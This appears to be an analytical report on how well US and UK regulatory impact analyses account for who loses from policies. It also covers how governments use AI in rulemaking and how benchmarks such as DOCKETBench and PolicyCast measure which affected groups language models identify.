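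*Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analyses* (Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser, 2016) examines 24 American rules from 2009 to 2013 that reduced risks to health or safety. Officials estimated how the health gains would be divided by race, income or education for three of the rules, all of them air pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. They did not show which groups of people would bear the costs for any of the 24. Often they simply stated that the rule would not harm the health of minorities, poor people or children, which can be true even if the rule raises poor families' electricity bills.

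These were also the better documented rules. Only 13 of the 54 major rules finalised in one year came with any breakdown of benefits and costs, according to the Mercatus Center's *Inflated Benefits in Agencies' Economic Analysis*, which draws on a 2011 government report.

Recent documents can look similar. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), published in October for a rule on oil and gas wells, has a chapter called "Economic Impacts and Distributional Analysis". The chapter has two sections, one on oil and gas markets and one on employment, but none on income, region or age.

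### The instructions officials had

Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003, tells US agencies to include a separate description of how benefits and costs fall on different groups, such as income bands, races and regions. Robinson and colleagues point out that it gives very little guidance on how to do this. It has no distributional weights, and so no value for η, the parameter used to calculate them.

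The British Treasury went further in the same year. Its Green Book encouraged departments to use weights and required them to justify leaving them out. The 2022 edition set η at 1.3, so a pound counts about two and a half times as much for someone on half the reference income. Yet Cecot and colleagues found weights in only five of 489 British analyses, all from one department. Two were for subsidies on heating bills, two for the minimum wage and one for home energy efficiency. Officials did not state the weights they used in the energy efficiency analysis.

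Even these five analyses give an incomplete account of losers. In the more recent heating analysis, officials multiplied payments to the poorest tenth of households by 5.3 and payments to the richest tenth by 0.3, but did not show who would pay for the subsidy. In the 2020 minimum wage analysis, they put the weighted gain to workers at £2 billion but left the £1.7 billion cost to employers unweighted. Whether that favours the policy depends on who ultimately bears the cost. It should get a low weight if it reduces wealthy shareholders' profits, and a high one if it raises prices in shops that poorer people use.

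In 2023 the US budget office took British practice as a precedent when it revised Circular A-4 to allow distributional weights, noting that the United Kingdom had used weighted analysis "for two decades". But the five weighted analyses that the audit found over five years are a weak precedent for regulation, though British officials may use weights more often for taxes and spending, which the audit did not cover.

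Business organisations, in comments published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the budget office to withdraw the draft revision and make only technical updates. Cordes (2026), one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, supported a revision with some reservations in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. The office kept the weights in the final version of 9 November 2023 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, was published in 2024. Acland worked on it at the Food and Drug Administration. Acland recommends caps of 5 and 0.2, which take effect at incomes of about $14,000 and $140,000 and imply an η of about 1.4.

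The new circular lasted less than fifteen months. *Executive Order 14192* (Trump, 2025), issued on 31 January 2025, directed the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. In April the office's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) returned the companion guidance on spending programmes to its 1992 text. American agencies therefore no longer have official weights, but the 2003 instruction to describe how benefits and costs fall on different groups is back in force. Britain now uses the 2026 edition of the Green Book, which includes a summary table of effects on groups and places.

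The gap remained even though the Biden administration told agencies from its first weeks to pay more attention to equity. Cecot and colleagues also looked at that administration's first two years. Of 21 analyses with money values for some benefits and costs, eight (again 38 per cent) covered a group. Officials wrote about environmental justice in seven of the eight, compared with five of the 17 earlier ones, but never estimated a group's net benefit. All of these analyses came before the 2023 circular, so they cannot show whether official weights would have made a difference.

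### Ranges, single figures and missing figures

Hahn and Dudley (2007), in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, scored 74 EPA analyses from 1982 to 1999, spanning three presidents. All of the analyses put a money value on at least some costs, but only about half did so for benefits. Under each president, no more than 13 per cent gave both a best estimate and a range for total benefits. Of all 74 analyses, 69 per cent gave no figure for net benefits. Quality varied widely between analyses, with no clear trend over time.

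The 24 rules that Robinson and colleagues studied look better on this point. Their list of official estimates includes a range of benefits for 19 rules and a range of costs for 11. This does not prove that practice improved, because they chose only rules with estimates of both benefits and costs.

Some of these ranges are very wide but still useful. The EPA put the yearly benefits of a sulphur dioxide standard between $2.8 billion and $38.6 billion, and the costs between $0.3 billion and $2.0 billion. The lowest benefit is above the highest cost, so a minister who counts all dollars equally does not need a narrower range. Other ranges are harder to interpret. For one set of car standards, the main estimate of benefits, $28.8 billion, is also the top of the range. Readers can see how much lower the benefits might be but not whether they could be higher, and the list doesn't include the likelihood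 of either end.

In January 2026 the EPA cited uncertainty when it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, 2026). The change first applied to a rule on power plant turbines. The agency had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million for the 2024 proposal, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, but it made no such estimate for the final rule.

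According to The Republic, the EPA argued that specific estimates without ranges had misled people. This complaint resembles Manski's criticism of incredible certitude, and a figure of "up to $670 million" does need a lower bound. But officials had given ranges before, putting the benefits of an earlier standard for fine particles between $3.0 billion and $7.5 billion a year. Another range would have let readers keep comparing the health benefits with the costs.

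An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency still considers health effects when it does not price them. That may be true, but readers of the published analysis have less information. The October analysis for oil and gas wells summarises the economic gains in millions of dollars and the increase in pollution in a separate table of emissions, so a minister can't subtract one from the other. An AI system that drops every uncertain figure would create the same imbalance whenever a policy's costs are easier to price than its benefits.

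### Why the gaps persist

Missing data is a good explanation for some omissions, but not all. A company that has to fit a filter may raise prices, hold down wages or accept lower profits, and each choice hurts different people. Robinson and colleagues found that agencies often lack the data to trace who is hurt. Health gains are easier to trace, because the government already records the age, job and location of people who die at work, and the age and location of those who die on the roads. Yet officials mostly didn't break those gains down by group either.

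Analysts can sometimes find substitute data. For a proposed rule on products containing talc, Acland identified the buyers from household shopping records and used a Federal Reserve survey of share ownership as a proxy for data on the industry's shareholders. This takes time that officials may not have. For a rule on heat at work, getting the most suitable injury records would have required a special request and a several-month wait.

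Officials may also assume that the effects are too small to matter. Robinson and colleagues calculate that a rule costing $1 billion averages less than $10 per American household, but would cost the poorest tenth of households about $87 each if they bore all of it. Officials can't tell from the average how the cost is distributed.

Agencies can have legal and political reasons not to publish a table of who loses from a rule. Congress may require a rule that leaves poor people worse off, while giving the agency no power to compensate them. Publishing their losses would then help the rule's opponents and delay the rule without helping the people it harms. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because agency staff refused to discuss the subject on the record with Robinson and colleagues.

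There is better evidence that analyses are incomplete because nobody insists that they be complete. Hahn and Dudley found that EPA officials did not calculate a net benefit in 16 of the 39 cases where they had money values for some costs and some benefits, although doing so needs no new data and almost no time. Hahn and Dudley suspect that weak enforcement was a major cause, since agencies faced few penalties for poor analysis, though some officials may have thought that too many effects were missing for the total to mean anything. Better guidance alone is probably not enough, because British departments had a formula and a value for η and still rarely used them.

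An AI model could shorten the search for substitute data and draft the table in minutes, but it could not supply data from a survey that nobody has carried out or make an agency publish an embarrassing result.

### What a count of documents cannot show

Coders can more easily record whether an analysis gives a range than judge whether the range is right. Hahn and Dudley gave a very high score to an EPA analysis of ozone standards, although critics had found that it did not substantiate the costs and left out the protection that ozone gives against ultraviolet light. Analyses of rules that make companies disclose information may score badly even when officials have done all they could, because the benefits are hard to measure.

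These audits also cover only the groups that officials named. The researchers did not make their own lists of affected people to check for omissions, so the audits provide a human baseline for distributional analysis and for reporting ranges, but hardly any for finding overlooked groups. If a model points out that children can't get bank cards, nobody can tell from these counts whether officials would have missed it. To find out, researchers would have to give officials and models the same proposal and compare their lists.

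The counts also cannot show whether disclosure changed a decision. Robinson and colleagues did not search the records of how agencies decided, and Cecot and colleagues call the effect on policy an open question. The methane rule on tribal lands gives a reason not to assume an effect. Officials estimated the net benefit for a group both when they introduced the limit and when they withdrew it, so similar information accompanied opposite decisions. The information may still have influenced the details, or the arguments of people who objected.

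Official analyses are public, so developers may well have trained models on many of them. A model that learned to write policy analyses from them could learn to give a total and leave out the losers. This is an inference, since none of these audits tested a model. Training text may also include guidance, academic criticism and charities' consultation responses, all of which discuss losers at length, and an official can ask the model for a distributional table. Researchers could test the inference by asking a model for the same impact analysis with and without that request, and recording which groups each version leaves out.

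## Observation of AI use in government

Nobody seems to have audited AI-assisted policy analyses the way Cecot, Robinson and their colleagues audited human ones. The public learns about them mostly from leaked meeting notes, press releases, freedom of information requests and software that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

### The US Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of Gemini, Google's language model, drafting a regulation. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported on it in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six employees. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest.

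The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed some keywords into Gemini, which produced something like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency explains a planned rule and invites comments. One employee recalled that the actual rule text, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, seemed to be missing.

At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review. He said getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting.

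A model could plausibly write the prose in twenty minutes, but an account of losers and unknowns depends on evidence that a model can't generate. With only 30 days, the officials who wrote the rule on heat at work could not have waited for the best injury records. One employee remembered the presenter also calling most of what goes into the preambles of rules "word salad". Agencies use the preamble to explain their reasons and usually to summarise costs and benefits, so a reader would look there for the losers. The stock assurances that Robinson and colleagues found in existing analyses support his complaint, but a model can produce such assurances instantly, whether or not they are true.

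The plan's defenders want faster rulemaking. Complex rules can take years to write, and the people a safety rule would protect go without it in the meantime. Academics told ProPublica that AI could be useful as a closely supervised research assistant. In *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, sees enormous potential in using AI to search existing regulations for duplication and departures from the law. It concedes that a court could strike down a new rule that contains errors.

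Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, complained that the department's leaders apparently accept the risks for the sake of speed.

The plan relies on employees to catch Gemini's mistakes, but the department has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, since Donald Trump returned to the White House. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a legal commentary, says the administration is working at cross-purposes by cutting staff while pursuing ambitious regulatory goals. An employee without much experience can correct a wrong figure in a draft, but she has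 to know the trade to notice that a draft on lorry brakes leaves out the small garages that would have to buy new equipment.

None of the people in ProPublica's account described anyone checking the demonstration draft for missing groups or overstated certainty. Three of them recalled that the presenter showed little concern about false statements in the drafts.

By January the department had used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to an employee briefed on the matter. It is unclear what happened to that rule. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists at least six proposals from July to September 2026, on subjects such as emergency medical kits and medical standards for people with diabetes. It gives only their titles, publication dates and comment deadlines, so it doesn't show whether any of them were first drafted with Gemini. The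 lawyer Jordan Ascher suggests that people who comment on rules should press agencies to disclose how they used AI, since existing law may not require disclosure in every case. Until agencies disclose this, researchers can't identify the AI-drafted rules and count the groups and ranges in them.

The plan may also be smaller than it sounded. Zerzan told colleagues that the department was the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI. But two technology officials in the administration doubted the department was leading any wider effort, and one called the claim marketing.

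### Sorting public comments

Several other American agencies use or test AI in rulemaking, mainly to handle public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, analyses comments with a generative AI tool. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to do this work by hand, photocopying comments, clipping them out and sorting them into categories.

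Comments matter a great deal for groups that officials overlooked, because they let those groups speak for themselves. A woman who pays her bus fare in cash can tell the department what it missed, but the minister will hear about it only if the summary includes her comment.

The British government has its own tool, Consult, for grouping and summarising consultation responses. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, by the London think tank the Institute for Government, repeats the government's claim that Consult works a thousand times faster than human analysts, but that figure doesn't show which responses the summary leaves out.

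The accuracy figures reported for Consult are unconfirmed and come from responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry in England and Wales. Consult's results reportedly matched those of at least one of two expert teams 83 per cent of the time, while the teams agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. These rates measure different things, so they do not show that the software is more reliable than the experts.

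Suppose the two teams and Consult each give every response one label, and the teams agree on 55 out of 100 responses. Consult then has two chances of a match on each of the other 45. A tool that copied the first team would agree with "at least one" team on all 100 responses, but with the second team on only 55.

A fair comparison would use Consult's agreement with one team at a time. The reported figures don't include this, but they put its average between 60.5 and 69 per cent. The average is highest if Consult matched both teams on all 55 responses where they agreed and one team on 28 others (55 + 28 ÷ 2 = 69). It is lowest if Consult matched one team on all 45 disputed responses and both teams on 38 others (38 + 45 ÷ 2 = 60.5). Consult may therefore have matched a team somewhat more often than the other team did, by 5.5 to 14 percentage points rather than 28.

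Even a fair agreement rate would be a poor measure of how well the tool handles small groups. If 100 of 10,000 responses mention children without bank cards and the tool mislabels every one, its labels can still match the experts' on 99 per cent of responses. A tester would have to check the rare themes separately to find missing losers, as some of the benchmark tests in the next section do.

Outsiders often can't run such a test because they don't know which program the government is using. In 2024 the British Ministry of Defence used AI to help analyse over 8,000 responses to its Strategic Defence Review, totalling 2.2 million words. Army Technology reported that, according to the minister Luke Pollard, this helped the review team concentrate on complex tasks such as challenging submissions in panel sessions (*UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome*). When the same outlet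 asked which program the team was using, the government refused to name it, saying that disclosure could harm future strategy and operations (*AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*).

The choice of method matters as well as the choice of program. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026), Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle used AI to read 63 United Nations policy documents in four different ways. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods, so an official still has to weigh speed, cost, depth and oversight. Her choice shapes the evidence that the government will act on.

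Officials can also tell a model to leave people out. Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, fears that an agency could instruct AI to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. He cites no case of this, but his fear has some basis. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT whether individual humanities grants fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. Government Executive reports that they asked for each answer in fewer than 120 characters. That leaves little room to explain a doubtful case, so the request itself would cause some of the false certainty in the answers. The public learned of the instruction only because of a lawsuit over the cancelled grants.

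### Redbox and the Copilot trial

Redbox, another British government tool, helps officials with documents such as submissions to ministers. Officials upload files, and Redbox gives passages from them to a language model as context for its answer. By early 2025, Redbox had more than 1,000 users in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the Institute for Government. In a public demonstration, officials had it analyse a document on problems with the National Grid and summarise ideas for improvement from a report by Ofgem, the energy regulator.

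Uploading sources should reduce factual errors, but the draft will tend to cover only what those sources cover. If an Ofgem report leaves out tenants who can't choose their energy supplier, a summary of it will probably omit them too. The Institute for Government makes a similar point about unwritten knowledge, such as which hospital targets staff have learned to game.

The institute also warns that a model's first draft may put some political principles ahead of others without making this explicit. If the official doesn't notice, the minister won't get the chance to ask about the trade-off. The worry is reasonable, but the institute gives no example of a Redbox draft that did this, and no count of how often drafts leave out losers or exaggerate certainty. It also notes that people make such mistakes, and that checking a model's work is much like checking a colleague's.

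The largest British figures measure time saved. In a three-month trial, more than 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, for tasks such as drafting documents, summarising emails and preparing reports. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, a UK government press release from June 2025. The government calculated that this was equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year.

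The 26 minutes is an average of the participants' own estimates. To report a saving, a civil servant has to guess how long the task would have taken without Copilot, and people who enjoy a new tool may overestimate that time. The press release mentions no comparison group of colleagues working without Copilot. With one, the government could have measured how long similar tasks took with and without it.

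Even accurate timing would not measure the quality of the documents. An official who spends 20 minutes on a briefing that used to take an hour has saved 40 minutes, whether or not the briefing mentions the 60,000 people who pay in cash. If her manager then spends an hour finding out who is missing, the department has lost time overall, even though her estimate is correct. The press release contains no measure of whether the documents were accurate, whom they left out or how they handled uncertainty.

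### How much official text comes from AI

Governments rarely label AI-assisted text, so journalists and researchers have turned to detectors, which look for statistical patterns in wording. The Telegraph used a detector called Pangram to test 260 British policy documents published over four months. Pangram classified 7 per cent of the material as AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to a December 2026 summary by Infox.ru, a Russian news site. The figure was 85 per cent for one Ministry of Defence document and over 70 per cent for some documents from the foreign and environment ministries.

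Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) describes how researchers in Scotland and Sweden studied about 4,200 motions, which are short proposals by members of the British parliament. They trained a detector on motions from 2014 to 2020 and on AI-written versions of the same motions. It flagged 243 motions, none of which disclosed AI help. The Economist estimates that AI helped to prepare about one in ten words in British parliamentary debates, in an analysis that the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list reprinted as *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026).

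| Texts | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| 260 UK policy documents | 7% | Unclear: documents, or text within them |
| UK motions, 2022 | 3.5% | Motions with some AI-assisted text |
| UK motions, 2024 | 6.1% | The same |
| UK motions, 2026 (to spring) | 15.0% | The same |
| Swedish motions, 2025–26 session | Nearly 10% | Motions produced with the aid of AI |
| UK parliamentary debates | About 10% | Words |

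Detectors can wrongly flag human writing, and they can miss AI text, especially if someone has edited it. Pangram, which makes the detector of the same name, puts its false alarm rate at about 1 in 10,000, but advises against testing bullet lists and writing based on templates. Many government documents are full of both. Still, false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole result. If 7 per cent means 18 of the 260 documents, even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a hundred times the company's figure, would account for fewer than three of them.

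The yearly figures for motions may overstate AI use. When the researchers tested their detector on motions from 2021, it wrongly flagged only one full text, but the yearly figures count any motion with at least one AI-assisted paragraph, which makes false positives more likely. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so some of the 3.5 per cent for that year is probably error. Even if all of it is error and the error rate has stayed the same, about 11 or 12 per cent of the 2026 motions contain AI text, so AI use has still risen.

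These figures don't measure how much of the thinking came from a model. A detector could flag nearly all of a document after an official had worked out who loses from a policy, written rough notes and asked a model to tidy the prose. It could also flag nothing if an official let a chatbot choose the options and the affected groups but wrote every sentence herself. The Telegraph's test measured wording, so it can't show whether the document that scored 85 per cent had a better account of losers than the others. Motions and speeches are also advocacy by politicians, which nobody expects to present both sides.

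### Who checks the drafts

In April 2026 Pollard told parliament that Ministry of Defence officials may use approved AI tools to help draft policy and legislation, and that they remain responsible for finalising and approving the result (Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026)). In November a freedom of information request revealed that the ministry doesn't track this use centrally and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces (Thomas's *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (2026)).

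Making the official responsible is sensible, because she knows the subject and a model can't be held accountable for a mistake. But without a central record, the ministry will struggle to learn from mistakes across many documents. If ten officials each overlook the families of reservists, each omission looks like an ordinary slip, and nobody can find out whether the same tool caused all ten omissions.

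The failures that do become public tend to be ones an outsider can check. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to Australia's employment department, after a university researcher noticed references to works that didn't exist. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. The department said the recommendations had not changed, which may be true, but a reader can no longer tell which of them were based on evidence.

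An invented reference is easier to detect than an omitted group, because a reader can search for the cited book and fail to find it, while an omission leaves nothing to look up. The Australian case is therefore good evidence that AI errors can get through a professional firm's review and reach a government, but it doesn't show how common such errors are, let alone how often reports leave out losers.

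### What a comparison would need

If researchers found that only eight of 100 AI-drafted impact analyses covered a group of people, that would be about the same rate that Cecot and colleagues found in human analyses. Without that comparison, the figure would look bad.

Comparing one department before and after it adopts AI isn't much better. If the Transportation Department's rules name fewer losers in 2027 than in 2024, Gemini might be the cause, but so might the 30-day target, leaders who asked for "good enough", or the departure of experienced lawyers. Comparing officials who use AI with those who don't has a similar flaw, since officials may use AI for their easiest documents, or for the ones they have no time to do properly.

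Random assignment would deal with these problems. A government could give the tool to half of its policy teams, chosen at random. People who don't know which teams had the tool could then count the groups and ranges in each document. Because so few human analyses cover a group at all, the trial would need about 250 analyses from each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 8 to 16 per cent in the share that do. The total of about 500 is slightly more than Cecot and colleagues collected from the whole British government for five years.

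A smaller test could use old proposals that have already been through consultation. Officials who haven't seen the responses would draft an analysis of a proposal, half of them with AI and half without. Researchers would then compare each list of affected groups with the people who wrote in to complain. The responses would leave out some losers, because people without time or internet access seldom reply to consultations, but they would at least include some whom the original officials had missed.

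## Benchmark tests of which affected groups models represent

Researchers who compare a model's list of affected groups with a trusted list get two scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the trusted list for a plan to end cash fares has eight groups: bus operators, card payers, older passengers, people without bank accounts, children, people whose partner controls the account, foreign visitors and drivers. A model names the first four and adds banks, which are not on the trusted list.

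Precision is the share of the model's answers that are on the list, here four out of five, or 80 per cent. Recall is the share of the list that the model found, here four out of eight, or 50 per cent. An official who saw only the precision would rate the draft highly even though it leaves out children and drivers.

Another model might name 20 groups, including all eight. Its recall is 100 per cent and its precision 40 per cent. Researchers often combine the two scores into one, called F1:

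F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The short list scores 0.62 and the long one 0.57, so F1 ranks the model that missed four groups above the model that missed none. This ranking is wrong for someone looking for overlooked losers, because an official can delete an unnecessary group but can't see that one is missing. Both scores also depend on who wrote the reference list. If banks would in fact lose money, the model was right, but its answer still counts as an error.

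### How DOCKETBench works

American rulemaking supplies ready-made lists of affected groups, because anyone can comment on a proposed rule and agencies must answer the significant comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. For their benchmark, DOCKETBench, published in November 2026, they kept 558 rulemakings, each with 5 to 100 provisions and at least three claims by commenters about them.

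A language model splits each proposed rule into provisions, such as a duty to report something or a ban on entering an area. Another model splits the comments into claims that each make one point. For example, it extracted five claims from an American Civil Liberties Union letter objecting to a plan to exempt a Homeland Security database on "insider threats" from parts of the Privacy Act. One claim was that employees might be unable to see or correct their own records. Near-identical form letters count once, so a campaign of 20,000 copies has no more weight than one letter. The 558 rulemakings yielded 43,371 distinct claims.

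The researchers then gave each tested model the provisions without the comments and asked what the public was likely to submit. The prompt told the model to consider industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts. For each of the model's claims, software found up to three of the most similar real claims. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, labelled each pair as making the same point, a related point, a different point or opposing points. Only pairs labelled as making the same point counted as matches.

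Across five models, 18 to 30 per cent of the models' claims matched a real one (precision), and the models found 27 to 40 per cent of the real claims (recall). The results include no human baseline, so these low figures are hard to interpret. An official asked to predict the comments might do no better. Recall is also capped in the largest rulemakings. GPT-5 mini wrote about 47 claims per rule, and each was compared with only three real claims, so it could match at most about 141. One rule drew 12,857 real claims.

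Some claims in real comments can't be inferred from the text of a proposal. One commenter on a restricted flying area pointed out that it would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule limited it to 36. A model given only the proposal could only guess that figure.

A claim can be useful even if no commenter made it. If nobody wrote in about children without bank cards, a model that mentioned them would score lower on precision, even though the minister needs to know about them. But most of the unmatched claims are probably less useful than that, given the kinds of argument the models made.

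### Fewer objections and less experience

Spangher and colleagues sorted claims by what they asked the agency to do and how they argued for it.

| | GPT-5 mini's claims | Commenters' claims |
|---|---|---|
| Change the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose it | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argue from procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
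| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A typical procedural claim is that a provision is unclear. If a minister's office used such claims to anticipate reactions to the end of cash fares, it would read a lot about the deadline for installing card readers and very little from passengers who want her to drop the plan. The prompt may have caused part of this difference, because it invited suggested edits by asking for concrete points about particular requirements and thresholds, an instruction the commenters didn't have.

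The lack of arguments from experience is harder to count as a fault. About one human claim in 17 argued from experience, compared with one in 125 of GPT-5 mini's, but a model has no bus journeys of its own to describe. A briefing with no anecdotes is better than one with invented anecdotes. The minister still needs real ones, and this result suggests that she should get them from passengers.

Commenters also concentrated on the parts of a rule that mattered to them, and addressed 46 per cent of provisions. The models spread their claims over 78 to 99 per cent. An official reading the models' claims would have trouble seeing which provision people were angry about.

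### Whose side the models take

To measure whose positions the models' output matched, Spangher and colleagues used only the pairs in which a model's point and a commenter's point agreed or conflicted, and calculated the share that agreed. If a union wanted shorter shifts for pilots and the model's output favored longer ones, that pair counted as a disagreement.

Four of the five models agreed most with government bodies, and four agreed least with labour unions. GPT-4o mini's agreement was 68 per cent with government bodies and 38 per cent with unions. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model in the test, which agreed most with industry (68 per cent) and least with unions (61 per cent). The margin of error puts GPT-5's union figure between 53 and 71 per cent, so it may not have had a gap.

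Spangher and colleagues estimate that subject matter explains about half of the gap between unions and everyone else. Three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models' claims, and the models tended to oppose safety arguments whoever made them.

Other commenters disagree with unions too. When Spangher and colleagues compared people's claims with those on other rules from the same agency, people agreed with unions 14 per cent of the time and with other groups 23 to 36 per cent of the time. The researchers write in their main text that models side against unions even more than people do, but conclude in an appendix that models are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are. The appendix's conclusion is safer to rely on, because the comparison within single rulemakings contains only six pairs involving unions. In the larger samples from those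 rulemakings, people agreed least with advocacy organisations.

A model can also disagree with a group without leaving it out, just as a briefing can report a union's objection without endorsing it. The researchers compared each group's share of the matched claims with the share expected by chance. Pooled over all the runs, every group came within about 4 per cent of its expected share. The models missed most of what unions said, but they missed most of what industry said as well. For a minister who wants to know who loses, these results are more encouraging than the agreement figures.

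All of these figures rely on models as judges. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a Stanford working paper on summaries of public debates, reports that model judges align only weakly with human judges. In DOCKETBench, a person who checked 52 pairs without seeing GPT-4o mini's labels agreed with them on 86.5 per cent. But four other models confirmed only 18 to 33 per cent of its "opposing" labels, and mostly called the pairs "related" instead. Unions still came lowest when the researchers repeated the calculation with two other judges, so the order of the groups is more reliable than the percentages.

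The tested models are also old. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. The researchers also ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. Because its union gap was small, current models may not share the gaps of GPT-4o mini.

### Telling a model to speak for a group

Persona prompting, which instructs a model to answer as a member of a named group, seems an obvious way to include missing viewpoints. Some researchers also bring simulated stakeholders into meetings of real people. Spangher and colleagues had models comment on each rule seven times: as a company or trade association, a labour union, an advocacy organisation, an expert, a state or local government, a law firm and an individual. They then pooled the answers.

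| Model | Precision | With personas | Recall | With personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 19.8% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 45.6% |

With personas, recall rose by 12 to 27 points and precision by at most 2.2 points. Most of the gain came from the models writing more claims. GPT-5 mini wrote about 151 claims per rule instead of 47, so an official would have to read about 104 more claims to find about 21 more that matched a real one. That might be worthwhile for an official who is looking for missing losers and has an afternoon to do it, but not for a minister. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, because it wrote about half as many claims with personas and its recall still rose by 12 points.

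The union persona was hardly better than the others at finding what unions had said. Across all seven personas, claims matched those of the persona's own group 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as expected by chance, and those of other groups 1.03 to 1.07 times as often. Personas mainly changed the position a model took, and not always in the expected direction. GPT-5 agreed with unions 76 per cent of the time when it wrote as a government and 51 per cent when it wrote as an individual.

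Personas can also produce false testimony. Writing as an individual about renewable fuel standards, GPT-5 mini wrote, "I saw friends and cousins pick up second jobs or leave town," but these friends and cousins don't exist. If the sentence reached a briefing without a label identifying it as persona output, a reader could mistake it for evidence about a real town.

Spangher and colleagues conclude that models lack information about these groups, not instructions to speak for them. When they gave GPT-5 relevant facts from comments on other rules, its claims became more realistic and its precision rose from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent. But its recall fell from 37.8 to 28.6 per cent, and it commented on fewer of the provisions that people cared about.

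### Who is affected, and do they gain or lose?

DOCKETBench scores arguments, so a model can do badly on it and still be able to identify which groups a policy would hurt. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, September 2026) introduces PolicyCast, a benchmark that tests this ability directly, though only for policies about AI. It is built from 1,260 laws, regulations and strategies and 711 expert analyses of them. Given a policy's title and summary, a model must identify which groups the policy materially affects and whether they gain or lose.

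In the main test, the groups are 12 broad categories such as "model developers" and "compute supply" (companies that provide computing power). F1 measures how well a model finds the affected groups. To score whether the model correctly predicts if a group gains or loses, Le and colleagues average the F1 for gains and the F1 for losses. A model that always gave the more common answer would be right 62 per cent of the time but score only 0.38, because its F1 for the other answer would be zero.

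The study compared two large models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, with Qwen2.5-7B, which is about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B. The small model was fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task) using policies from before 2024. The test used 644 records from 2024 onwards.

| Model | Finding affected groups (F1) | Recall | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | Not recorded | 0.51 |
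| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.62 | Not recorded | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.39 | 69% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with past cases | 0.42 | 52% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.40 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with past cases | 0.43 | 79% | 0.66 |

The fine-tuned model scored clearly higher on both measures, which suggests that a small model trained on a government's own past policies could outperform a much larger general one. But an F1 of 0.62 is compatible with any recall from about 45 to 100 per cent, so the small model may have missed more affected groups than Qwen2.5-72B, which found nine in ten but also named many that did not belong.

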